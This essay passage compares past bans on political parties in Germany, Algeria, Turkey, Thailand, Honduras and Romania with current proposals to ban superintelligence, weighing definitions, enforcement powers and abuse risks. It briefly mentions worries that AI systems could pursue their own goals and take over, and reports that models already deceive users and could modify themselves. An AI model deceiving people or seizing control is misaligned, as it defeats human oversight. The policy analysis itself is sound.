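When the Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it also forbade anyone to create "substitute organizations" for it (German History in Documents and Images, *Verdict of the Federal Constitutional Court Banning the KPD*). This was sensible, because the party could otherwise have changed its name and carried on. But courts then had to decide what counted as a substitute, and most of that work fell to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court.

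Kißener and Roth (2025), in *Staatsschutz im Ost-West-Konflikt*, describe how broadly its judges applied the law. In 1961 they defined a substitute organisation as any group that took the party's place in pursuing even some of its unconstitutional aims, openly or secretly, however briefly. It was a crime to hand out leaflets for the party, to ask West German teachers on behalf of an East German organisation whether they would like to visit, or to arrange joint sports competitions. When a Frankfurt court acquitted seven members of an independent voters' group, the federal judges overturned the acquittals because the lower court had defined "substitute organisation" too narrowly.

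The judges had required little proof of intent even before the ban. One defendant said he did not want his son to sit in a Russian tank or an American warplane, and he supported no particular system. The judges did not object to these views, but they held that he had the necessary intent because he knew his organisation agitated against the government. After the ban, they also let prosecutors punish people for work they had done for the party while it was still legal, until the Constitutional Court stopped this in 1961.

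The federal prosecutor had fewer than 200 investigations in 1958 and more than 1,000 in 1960–62, and the total for the whole country reached 10,222 in 1963. About one investigation in twenty led to a conviction. The lawyer Rolf Gössner, writing in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, estimates that there were roughly 10,000 convictions and that the investigations directly or indirectly affected more than half a million people. He is a critic of the prosecutions and his figures are rough, but he is surely right that people suffered without being convicted, since some lost their jobs or spent months in solitary confinement.

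The threat was real. East Germany funded the illegal party and housed its leaders, and more than three quarters of the state-security cases before the Federal Court of Justice concerned spying. But the government's suspicions extended well beyond spies. In February 1961 the interior minister gave parliament a list of Communist front organisations and Communist-influenced groups, which included a women's peace movement, campaigns against nuclear weapons, and associations of Auschwitz and Buchenwald survivors. Communists did join such groups, partly because their own party was banned.

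### The 1972 decree on public employees

In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed to keep extremists out of public employment. Germans usually call the agreement the Radicals Decree, though the historian Dominik Rigoll points out that it was a resolution to remind the public of existing law. Civil servants had to guarantee that they would always stand up for the free democratic order. Public employers checked this by routinely asking the domestic intelligence service about applicants, including aspiring teachers, postal workers and railway workers.

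The usual figures appear in *Aufarbeitung und Entschädigung für erlittenes Unrecht durch den sogenannten Radikalenerlass*, the German federal government's 2022 answer to a question from the Left party. The party quoted what an earlier government had told the International Labour Organization: 11,000 proceedings, 2,200 disciplinary cases, 1,250 rejected applicants and 265 dismissals. The 2022 government replied that it had no statistics of its own. Estimates of how many people the authorities screened range from about one million to 3.5 million. If these figures are roughly right, the authorities rejected at most one person in 800.

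The state examined the politics of a huge number of loyal people to find very few whom it considered disloyal. A defender of the decree could say that the small number shows restraint, but a student could not know which demonstration might later keep her from getting a teaching job. Dorothea Vogt, who taught French and German at a secondary school in Lower Saxony, lost her post because she was active in a legal Communist party, although nobody had complained about her lessons. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated her freedom of expression. By then Brandt had called the decree a mistake and the states had ended the routine checks, the last state doing so in 1991.

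In both episodes, the authorities gradually came to act on suspicion instead of evidence. They first acted against a party whose aims a court had examined at length, and later against people who had only attended a meeting or known a colleague that was under suspicion.

A ban on superintelligence could go wrong in the same way because it would need a rule against substitutes. Without one, a company could divide a forbidden project among subsidiaries and claim that none was building superintelligence. But if the law forbade any work that "contributes to" superintelligence, it would cover much of mathematics and chip design, and prosecutors could investigate a researcher because of where she used to work. Universities might quietly stop hiring people who had spoken in favour of superintelligence. A better law would make prosecutors prove that a particular project exceeded a stated limit and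 that the accused knew it.

### Algeria's cancelled election

Algeria had been a one-party state until 1989. In December 1991 it held the first round of its first free parliamentary election, and the Islamic Salvation Front won 188 of the 231 seats that were settled outright. It needed 28 more for a majority in the second round, scheduled for three weeks later. On 11 January 1992 the president resigned under pressure from the army, which then cancelled the second round.

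The generals and their secular supporters said they were saving democracy from a party that would use one election to abolish all later ones. They had some evidence, since Ali Belhadj, one of the Front's two main leaders, had openly called democracy un-Islamic. Other members seemed willing to work within the constitution, and nobody can know which faction would have prevailed in office. Under van den Bergh's argument, a democracy could have refused a decision to end elections. But the generals who intervened had never won an election themselves, and the Front had not yet proposed ending elections.

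A civil war followed in which between 100,000 and 200,000 people died. Rijpkema is right that the army acted too late, but this criticism understates what the army did. The generals put their own council in charge of the country and declared a state of emergency in February 1992. The fighting had mostly ended by 2002, but the state of emergency lasted until 2011, when the government, worried by protests across the Arab world, lifted it.

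Emergency powers could outlast the emergency even more easily under an AI ban. A government that discovered a secret project close to completion might have good reason to seize a data centre, cut off its electricity and detain the staff within hours. People can see when the shooting stops in a civil war, but the danger from AI never clearly ends, because chips keep improving and somebody could always be building another system in a warehouse. A minister who wanted to keep the powers would have a plausible excuse every year. The powers would therefore need to expire after a short period unless the legislature voted to renew them.

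### Turkey's closed parties

Kouroutakis counts more than twenty bans on Turkish parties, most of them Kurdish or Islamist. The Turkish constitution protects not only democracy but also secularism and the indivisible unity of the state and the nation. For decades prosecutors and judges read these principles so broadly that parties struggled to represent Kurdish interests in parliament without risking a ban.

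Turkey's Constitutional Court closed a small party called ÖZDEP in 1993. The party's programme referred to self-determination for the Kurds and proposed abolishing the government department that manages mosques and pays imams. The court considered the proposal to abolish the department an attack on secularism, and this was part of its reason for the closure, although many secular people elsewhere would regard separating the state from the mosques as the purpose of secularism. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the closure violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It has ruled against Turkey in most party-closure cases. The main exception is its approval of the ban on Refah, an Islamist party that had led a government.

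Attempts to close Turkish parties also continued after power changed hands. In 2008, six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to close the governing AKP, a successor to Refah's movement that had won 47 per cent of the vote a year earlier. Closure required seven votes, so the court cut the party's state funding instead. In 2021, with the AKP still in power, the chief prosecutor asked the same court to close the main pro-Kurdish party.

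In Turkey, the protected core grew to include a particular view of religion and of the nation. An AI ban would protect the people's power to make and revise collective decisions, and this core could grow in the same way. Some people will say that human control also requires human jobs, human teachers or news written by humans. These may be good policies, but voters can still change the rules in a country with automated newspapers. A government could even argue that a chatbot that criticises it undermines human control over public opinion. Kuo's worry about lower standards of justification applies here too, since "human control" is at least as vague as "democracy". Courts should therefore be able to remove a system from the list of banned systems if it would leave voters' power to decide intact.

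### Thailand's dissolved parties

Thailand's Future Forward party came third in the 2019 election with more than six million votes. It wanted to reduce the political power of the army, which had taken over the country in 2014. In February 2020 the Constitutional Court dissolved the party and barred its leaders from politics for ten years because the party's head, a wealthy businessman, had lent it 191 million baht (about six million dollars). Rules against rich donors protect democracy, but a loan that the party had disclosed is an odd reason for these penalties.

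Its members carried on as Move Forward, which won more seats than any other party in 2023. Senators chosen by the military government stopped its leader from becoming prime minister. Move Forward had proposed softening the law on insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In January 2024 the court held that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the democratic system with the king as head of state. That August it dissolved the party and barred eleven of its executives from politics, again for ten years. Most of the party's remaining members of parliament joined a new party within days.

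Move Forward wanted to change a criminal law by a vote in parliament, and shorter sentences for the king's critics would not have ended the monarchy. The court's defenders can still say that it only applied the constitution, which does protect the monarchy. But the main problem was that parties that wanted to limit the army's influence had to defend themselves before this court. Military rulers had overseen the writing of the constitution, and senators they had chosen approved the court's new members.

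Independent judges cannot always solve this problem, because they may defer to a government in a crisis. Kouroutakis thinks the US Supreme Court did this when it upheld the convictions of Communist leaders in 1951. He is also suspicious of laws that target a single party. After prosecutors charged the leaders of the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn in 2013, the Greek parliament passed a law suspending public funds for any party if its leader or a fifth of its members of parliament were in detention on serious charges. The law was worded generally, but everyone knew it was aimed at Golden Dawn.

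Legislators could easily write an AI ban that way. They could set the limit on computing power so that it covered one company but not its main competitor, perhaps because the competitor had donated more or employed more people in politically important districts. The state may also want superintelligence for itself, a temptation that officials don't face when they judge parties. A government that closed every private project while its army continued in secret would make human disempowerment more likely and remove the people best able to notice. A ban should therefore apply to the government's own projects, and independent inspectors should be able to visit them.

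### Honduras and the term limit nobody could change

After decades of coups and military rule, Honduras adopted a constitution in 1982 under which nobody could be president twice. The term limit could not be amended, and any official who proposed changing it was to lose office at once and stay out of public office for ten years.

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a poll on whether the November ballot should include a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Courts ordered him to stop, but he went ahead. His opponents said that he wanted to stay in power and had therefore already forfeited the presidency. On 28 June, the morning of the poll, soldiers took him from his house and flew him to Costa Rica, although the constitution forbids sending Hondurans into exile. Congress replaced him the same day. Hondurans would have elected his successor in the same November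 election, so the poll could not by itself have given him a second term.

Zelaya's opponents fairly complained that he had defied the courts. But they also treated the existing constitution as democracy itself, and a proposal to ask voters about replacing it as treason. In 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set the term limit aside at the request of a former president and several members of Congress. Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges three years earlier, when Juan Orlando Hernández presided over it. Hernández was president by the time of the ruling. He ran again in 2017 and won an election so doubtful that the Organization of American States called for a new one.

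The unamendable clause gave Zelaya's enemies a reason to remove him, but it did not stop a later president with friendlier judges from seeking re-election. It probably did more harm than an ordinary term limit would have, because Zelaya's opponents could treat even discussing it as an offence.

An entrenched ban on superintelligence should not copy the rule against proposing a change, because people must be free to campaign for repeal. A less obvious danger is that one faction adds the rest of its programme to the clause. A left-wing majority could entrench public ownership of all large data centres along with the ban, while a right-wing majority could entrench low taxes on permitted AI. Each would say that human control depends on the added policy. The other side would have a reason to oppose the whole clause, including the ban, which it might otherwise have accepted.

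### Romania and the AfD, where people still disagree

Romania is a harder case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok that looked like the work of a foreign state. The judges held that voters had not been able to form their opinions freely and that the candidates had not competed on equal terms. In March 2025 the election authorities rejected his candidacy for the new election, and the court upheld the decision.

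In Verfassungsblog's *Defending Democracy Against Itself* (2026), the legal scholar Bojan Bugaric argues that the court may have exceeded its powers and entered politics, and that bans tend to confirm voters' belief that distant elites are running the country. The government also published little evidence. Its documents described suspicious accounts but did not show how many votes the accounts had changed, and nobody claimed that officials had miscounted.

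A defender can answer that a candidate who hides who paid for his campaign has cheated, and that the judges had two days to decide. They only postponed the people's choice, since Romanians voted again in May 2025. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won the first round with about 41 per cent, but the centrist mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, beat him in the second. In *Ballots or Bans* (Social Europe, 2025), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor writes that this outcome suggests voters can stop such threats at the ballot box. The outcome does suggest this, but it came after judges had removed the previous winner, so both sides can cite it.

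In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu with involvement in a plot against the constitutional order, which he denies. A conviction would make the court's decision look wiser, but it would not show that the judges had enough evidence in December 2024. Scholars were still arguing in 2026 about whether they had. If a government ever closes an AI project based on secret intelligence, people will argue in much the same way about whether the evidence was sufficient, so it would be wise to show it to outside experts before the closure or very soon after.

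In Germany the dispute concerns a ban on the Alternative for Germany (AfD) that may never happen. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the AfD as an extremist party in a 1,100-page report, but suspended the label a few days later while the party challenged it in court. The Social Democrats and the Greens wanted to start proceedings for a ban. Chancellor Friedrich Merz was sceptical and said it looked too much like eliminating a competitor. As of late 2026 the AfD is still legal.

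Pistor replies to Merz that you can beat competitors by democratic means only if they accept democratic rules, and that nobody would give the championship to a team that planned to ignore the referee, however enthusiastic its fans were. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a referee penalises fouls after players commit them, whereas a party ban excludes a party for what it is likely to do. The AfD has so far taken part in elections and accepted that other parties govern. Supporters of a ban answer that the Nazis also took part in elections, and that if the state waited for a party to break the rules, nobody would be left to enforce them.

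Bugaric thinks democratic parties should address the grievances that win populists votes. He is probably right that they should do this in any case, but he says little about what they should do if it fails. His warning that governments would use bans against ordinary opponents has some support from Slovenia, where someone asked the Constitutional Court to ban both a left-wing party and the mainstream Social Democrats. But the court rejected the petition as unfounded, which suggests that courts can block such bans.

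The Romanian and German cases avoid some of the faults of the older ones. Courts have the final decision in both countries, Romania held its new election within six months, and any German ban would follow long public proceedings. People mostly dispute whether the evidence is strong enough. Reasonable people can differ on that, and calling either case an abuse would assume that the evidence is too weak.

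### Bans that defenders count as successes

Defenders of militant democracy can point to bans that seem to have worked, such as West Germany's first. The Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi party with about 35,000 members, dissolved itself in September 1952 because it expected to lose its case, and the Federal Constitutional Court banned it a month later. *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD nach den Verbotsurteilen des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2013), by the German parliament's research service, describes what its leaders did next. They tried to merge with a similar party, whose members feared a takeover. In Lower Saxony the authorities excluded 61 voters' groups from local elections because they looked like fronts for the banned party. A last attempt to form a successor collapsed in the summer of 1953 amid quarrels among the old leaders. One of them, Fritz Dorls, eventually did paid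 work for the domestic intelligence service.

No serious far-right party established itself for a long time after the ban, and the ones that tried had to tone down their language for fear of being banned too. The far right also stayed weak because conservative and liberal parties competed for the banned party's 367,000 or so voters, partly by hiring its officials and adopting some of its nationalist positions. That may have made the officials more moderate, but it also brought some of their ideas into respectable politics.

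The ban on the Communist Party also reduced its membership, from about 70,000 in 1956 to about 12,000 within a few years and at most 7,000 by 1964. The party had so little influence in 1957 that it told its supporters to vote for the Social Democrats. But most of its voters had stopped voting for it before the ban.

Rijpkema relies largely on the British political scientist Tim Bale, who tested two common objections to party bans in 2007 and found that neither was generally true. One is that a banned party simply starts again under a new name, and the other is that its members go underground and become more dangerous. The parties that followed Refah in Turkey and Vlaams Blok in Belgium were less anti-democratic than their predecessors. Rijpkema adds that after Spain banned Batasuna, the Basque separatist party close to the armed group ETA, its leader began a process towards peace.

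Bale's findings were reasonable when he published them, but later events have cast doubt on some of them. The AKP, which grew out of Refah's movement, did look moderate in 2007. Its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has since jailed journalists and pro-Kurdish politicians and greatly expanded the powers of the presidency, and in March 2025 the police arrested the mayor of Istanbul, his main rival. Kouroutakis uses the term "frontstage moderation" for parties that soften their public statements while keeping their radicals behind the scenes. A ban may change a party's aims or may only teach the party to hide them, and outsiders cannot tell which for years.

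In 2004 a Belgian court convicted organisations linked to Vlaams Blok of inciting discrimination. The party wasn't strictly banned, but it refounded itself as Vlaams Belang. Its vote collapsed over the next ten years, then recovered, and in 2024 it came second in Flanders.

Batasuna is the best example for defenders of party bans. Spain banned it in 2003, ETA announced the end of its armed campaign in 2011, and the courts allowed a successor party the next year because its statutes rejected violence. Basque separatists now have a strong legal party, and bombings on their behalf have stopped. But the police had also arrested one ETA leader after another, and much of the Basque public had lost patience with the killing. The ban and the prospect of returning to parliament seem to have given Batasuna's politicians additional reasons to break with ETA.

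In the Czech Republic a ban achieved much less. When a court closed the far-right Workers' Party in 2010, its members only had to join a successor that already existed. Rijpkema therefore recommends that successor parties be illegal, that re-founding a banned party be a crime, and that members of parliament who try it lose their seats. A ban needs such rules to work, but they are also the most open to abuse. West German judges stretched very similar rules to cover leaflets and sports competitions.

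Rijpkema's advice to welcome former members back carries less risk. He cites research on far-right groups, particularly in the Netherlands, which found that members struggled to leave because the stigma followed them. West Germany did the opposite in the 1970s when it denied people jobs because of their political associations. If a legislature closed an AI project, its engineers would need other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments helped pay its weapons scientists for civilian research so they would not sell their skills abroad. Offering AI researchers work on safety or medicine would probably prevent more secret projects than threatening them with prison.

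### What a record like this can prove

It is hard to show that banning a party prevented a dictatorship, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. West Germany banned a neo-Nazi party in the 1950s and had no second Nazi dictatorship. But its economy also grew by about 8 per cent a year in that decade, American troops were stationed there, and millions of people remembered how the last dictatorship had ended.

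Italy's constitution forbids anyone to re-establish the Fascist Party, but the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement sat in parliament from 1948 until 1995 without being banned, and Italy remained a democracy. This suggests that West Germany might have remained a democracy without its bans too. The German authorities had banned the Nazi Party after Hitler's failed putsch in 1923, then let him refound it in 1925, which can be read as evidence either that they should have kept the ban or that bans don't work. Two or three countries are too few to show whether bans protect democracy, especially since governments tend to ban parties that are already weak, which makes the bans look more effective than they are.

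Abuses are easier to observe than successes. Dorothea Vogt's case is documented in court records, while the people whom a ban saved from dictatorship, if there were any, don't know that it did. A list of cases will therefore tend to make militant democracy look worse than it is. It will also include some governments that would have behaved badly under any doctrine, such as the Algerian generals, who had the military power to act without one. But this does not excuse West Germany, which had independent courts, a free press and a fairly narrow constitutional rule, but still prosecuted people for leaflets. If that can happen in one of the better-run democracies, supporters of an AI ban cannot assume that their own officials will be more careful.

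A ban on superintelligence would be even harder to assess than a party ban. When a party is banned, researchers can see where its voters go. If a ban on superintelligence held for thirty uneventful years, its supporters would say it had saved self-government, its opponents would say superintelligence had never been close or never been dangerous, and the lack of incident would be consistent with both claims. Some evidence would help a little, such as the number of secret projects inspectors found and how permitted systems behaved in tests as they improved.

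The harm done by enforcement would be much easier to measure. A legislature could require the authorities to publish every year how many people and companies they had investigated, how many cases had ended in a conviction, and how many closures a court had overturned. West Germans had to wait for historians to add up most of these numbers. Nineteen investigations in twenty led to no conviction. If parliament had received the figures every year, that might have started an argument in 1958, when the federal prosecutor still had fewer than 200 investigations.

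## How current ban proposals fare against these tests

West German prosecutors could charge people over leaflets because judges had read the ban on substitute organisations broadly. The effect of a superintelligence ban will also depend heavily on how it is worded and who interprets it. Three current proposals are prominent or detailed enough to examine: a public statement, a draft international agreement and a bill in the US Congress.

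### A statement, a draft agreement and a bill

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only if there were both a broad consensus among scientists that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Hardin cites an American poll in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes further than the poll supports, because someone can want more regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

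Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit together on its executive council. The coalition would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10^24 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, but some research would become illegal. The halt might last decades, but it is a conditional ban, since it would end once developers could proceed safely.

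Sanders and Casar unveiled the full Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, almost three weeks after announcing it. They have described what it forbids in two ways. Their published summary includes systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of domains. Their 23 September press release, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says a system must exceed human performance across most domains, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text likewise requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports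 that OpenAI's president said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the law covered systems that only match people, a court might find that it banned a product already on the market.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", which Stan reports means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

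The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The sponsors said on 23 September that they had introduced it, but Roll Call described it that day as still unnumbered. The Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if the party wins both houses in November. Even then, President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in the week of 23 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

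### What the sponsors mean by "permanent"

Sen. Bernie Sanders called for "a permanent BAN on superintelligence" when he announced the bill, and both of the sponsors' press releases also use the word "permanent." The release from Sanders's office contrasts the permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, so "permanent" seems to mean that the ban has no end date.

It does not mean that the ban is entrenched. Whatever a federal statute says about itself, a later Congress can repeal it.

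Even ordinary repeal of an American statute is hard. Both houses have to agree, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto the result. If a majority of voters came to want superintelligence, they might have to wait years for repeal, because 41 senators could block it. The ban would therefore have a good deal of protection even without the entrenchment its supporters want. For opponents of entrenchment, the possibility of ordinary repeal is reassuring only up to a point.

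### The reasons the proposers give

None of the proposers uses militant democracy to justify these bans. Scher and colleagues mainly want humanity to survive. They worry that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and take over, though they also invite support from people with other worries, such as mass unemployment or war.

The Future of Life Institute's signatories have more varied reasons. Hardin lists the loss of civil liberties, the erosion of human control, national security and extinction. Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that AI developers never asked for humanity's consent.

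Casar emphasises survival, and the bill's mention of systems that could overthrow the federal government adds a concern for sovereignty, which any state would share. Sanders comes closest to a democratic argument when he says that the world's people, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine their future. But this supports public control of AI at least as well as it supports a ban. To reach premise 1, he would have to add that a people may refuse a decision because they could never reverse it. Prince Harry, who signed the institute's statement, says something similar, "There is no second chance", but he was talking about steering technology, not about elections.

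### Six questions

The history of party bans suggests six questions to ask about any ban on superintelligence.

| Question | Future of Life Institute statement | Draft international agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as its sponsors describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the forbidden thing defined narrowly? | No. It covers AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Partly. Training has a numerical limit, research does not | Partly. The pause has a numerical limit, the ban does not |
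| Who decides that a system falls under it? | Not stated | A council led by the US and China, with a technical body | A new federal department with scientific advisers |
| Does it bind governments and their militaries? | It makes no exception but gives no details | It is meant to stop secret projects by any state | Unclear. It binds any "person or entity" |
| Does it leave debate about repeal free? | Yes. Lifting the ban depends on public support | It restricts some research that the debate might need | The sponsors propose no limit on debate |
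| How is it reviewed and ended? | When scientists and the public agree | Members can change the limits, and the halt ends when development is safe | The ban ends only by repeal, the pause when rules are ready |
| What powers does it create? | None | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, sanctions, disruption of forbidden projects | Monitoring, charters, destruction of systems, dissolution of companies, up to 20 years in prison |

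The statement leaves most of these questions open, which is a minor fault in a petition. But a government could claim that almost any set of rules implements the statement, so people who signed it might be disappointed by the resulting law.

### What the proposals forbid, and who decides

The bill's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply in a criminal court. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* calls the term "nebulous", and companies now use it in their marketing. Companies also learn much of what a system can do only after training it. Engineers could face up to 20 years in prison for building a system that turned out to exceed human performance in 55 per cent of domains, on one possible list of domains. The law would be much fairer if prosecutors had to prove that the engineers knew what they were building.

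The sponsors' list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" raises a similar problem. It includes the ability of systems to deceive humans, modify their own functions, and help design weapons of mass destruction. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display such characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. This difference matters because Scher and colleagues say that current models already lie to their users. If the ability to deceive were enough for a ban, the ban would cover ordinary chatbots, yet Casar says he doesn't want to pause all AI.

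The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations is much easier to check. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing to train, and nobody thinks it is superintelligent. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit deliberately, because nobody knows how much computing makes a system dangerous, and because better methods will make systems trained at the limit more capable over time. This is a reasonable argument for a safety margin, but the larger the margin, the more harmless work the ban forbids, and the harder it is to show that a milder measure wouldn't be enough. The bill's pause starts at 10^25 operations, ten times the draft agreement's limit. The European Union uses the same figure to identify models that need extra safety checks, but doesn't forbid anyone to train them.

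The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would presumably answer to the president, like other cabinet departments. If Congress passed the bill over Trump's veto, officials chosen by a president who wants to encourage superintelligence would enforce a ban on it. They could interpret "most domains" so strictly that no system ever qualified. The pause lasts until the department is fully staffed, so a president with the opposite views could prolong it by leaving posts unfilled. Requiring Congress to vote by a fixed date on extending the pause would prevent this. Companies could challenge the department's decisions in court unless Congress took that right away, and since 2024 American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

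The draft agreement leaves far more people without a say. About four fifths of the world's population live outside the United States and China, the council's first members, and only Americans could vote their government out. Scher and colleagues want few states on the council so that members can change the agreement quickly, which is useful when technology moves fast, and they would let other powerful states join. But the coalition might use sanctions to make reluctant countries join, so a democracy such as Brazil could have to obey rules that its voters had no part in making.

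### Governments, armies and other countries

The sponsors say that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but they don't say whether this includes the US Army. American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed when it ruled against the Postal Service in a 2019 patent case. "Entity" may be broader, but Congress should state explicitly whether the ban covers the federal government rather than leave that to a presumption.

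The draft agreement is better in this respect. Its purpose is to assure the American and Chinese governments that neither is advancing towards superintelligence, and an exception for military projects would defeat that purpose.

Another weakness of the bill, as of any national ban, is that it would not stop development abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They add that catching up would not mean building superintelligence, since nobody knows how long it would take to get there from today's best systems. The sponsors seem aware of the problem. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory pause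 until other countries have agreed to one. But if the negotiations failed, the permanent ban would remain in force at home and might not protect anyone.

### Debate and the conditions for ending a ban

All three proposals seem to leave people free to campaign for superintelligence. The bill would punish attempts to "violate or circumvent" it, and a prosecutor might read this as covering a paper on how to train powerful systems with less computing power. The First Amendment would probably protect the paper, but the risk of prosecution might still deter its author from publishing it. The draft agreement's restrictions on research are a bigger obstacle to campaigning, because people who want to lift the halt will need evidence that superintelligence can be safe.

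The conditions for lifting a ban also need more detail. The Future of Life Institute requires "strong" public buy-in but does not say how much support is enough or whose support counts. The condition might be met if 60 per cent of Americans agreed, even if most Indians and Nigerians disagreed. A government that wanted to proceed could also word a poll to get the answer it wanted, so a referendum would be a safer test.

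Scher and colleagues say their halt would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. By that description, governments could lift it once they judged the danger to be over, even if most people on Earth objected. The institute's requirement of public support would be worth adding to their proposal.

### Whether enforcement could create the power it is meant to prevent

A ban on superintelligence is supposed to stop anyone from gaining power that the people could not take back. To enforce it, officials would have to know where the world's AI chips are, enter the buildings that house them and tell some scientists what not to study. If those officials escaped democratic control, the ban would have helped create the kind of power it was supposed to prevent.

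Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could increase authoritarian risk in some ways, but think it would create "less risk than the current trajectory". They have a point, since better AI could give governments better surveillance and propaganda, and a halt would limit how good these become. But the comparison is less favourable than it looks, because governments could keep using existing AI to watch their citizens and could have a register of chips as well.

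Supporters of a ban can also reply that states already prohibit many dangerous technologies, and that one more prohibition would add little to their power. This reply is fairly strong, since international inspectors have visited nuclear sites for more than sixty years and chemical plants since 1997, and no democracy has become a dictatorship because of these inspections.

Courts have also kept such a prohibition within limits when prosecutors stretched it too far. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, smeared irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law against chemical weapons, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law did not cover what she had done.

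AI chips suit this kind of control fairly well. Scher and colleagues point out that the most advanced projects need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that the supply chain is concentrated. Very few people keep half a million dollars' worth of AI chips at home, so inspectors would at first visit data centres rather than homes.

The reply is weaker when the forbidden thing is something many people want. During Prohibition, federal agents tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without a warrant, and in 1928 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. America repealed its ban on alcohol in 1933 and Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, but the court did not overrule the Olmstead decision until 1967. Enforcing a single ban had weakened everyone's protection against the police for decades. Advanced AI is worth far more than whisky, so companies and governments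 would have strong reasons to evade a ban, and the authorities would have reasons to ask for more powers.

A ban on superintelligence also has to succeed every time, unlike a ban on heroin, where police who miss one shipment can look for the next. If inspectors miss one project that nobody can later control, they may not get a second chance. Officials could use this argument to justify almost any extra power, and it would be difficult to say when they had enough.

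The reply's most serious weakness is that the limits would probably have to tighten as developers learned to do more with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halved every year. To keep forbidding that ability, the coalition would have to lower its limit a thousandfold in ten years, from 10^24 operations to about 10^21. This is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would now start monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed would need roughly two to four years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a day to perform 10^21, so inspectors would have to check university departments and small offices as well as giant data centres.

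Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by restricting research towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. If the restriction worked, the limit on computing could stay roughly where it was. But the authorities would then have to control ideas as well as machines, by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may eventually expand. To make a ban last, authorities would therefore have to monitor either smaller and smaller computers or more and more research, and neither task is much like inspecting a chemical plant.

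American nuclear law shows how far control of ideas can go. The government treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the start, even if a private citizen works them out alone. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though the author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. This law affects few people, because bomb designs have almost no peaceful uses. A similar rule for AI would reach much further, because a better training method for a dangerous AI system might also improve translation software or help to find new medicines.

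New technology could make the monitoring less intrusive. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that show whether the chips are being used for training, so that inspectors could visit less often. This would be good for privacy if the chips revealed nothing else. Letting officials also switch the chips off remotely would be much more dangerous, because a government could then disable a hostile newspaper's computers a week before an election.

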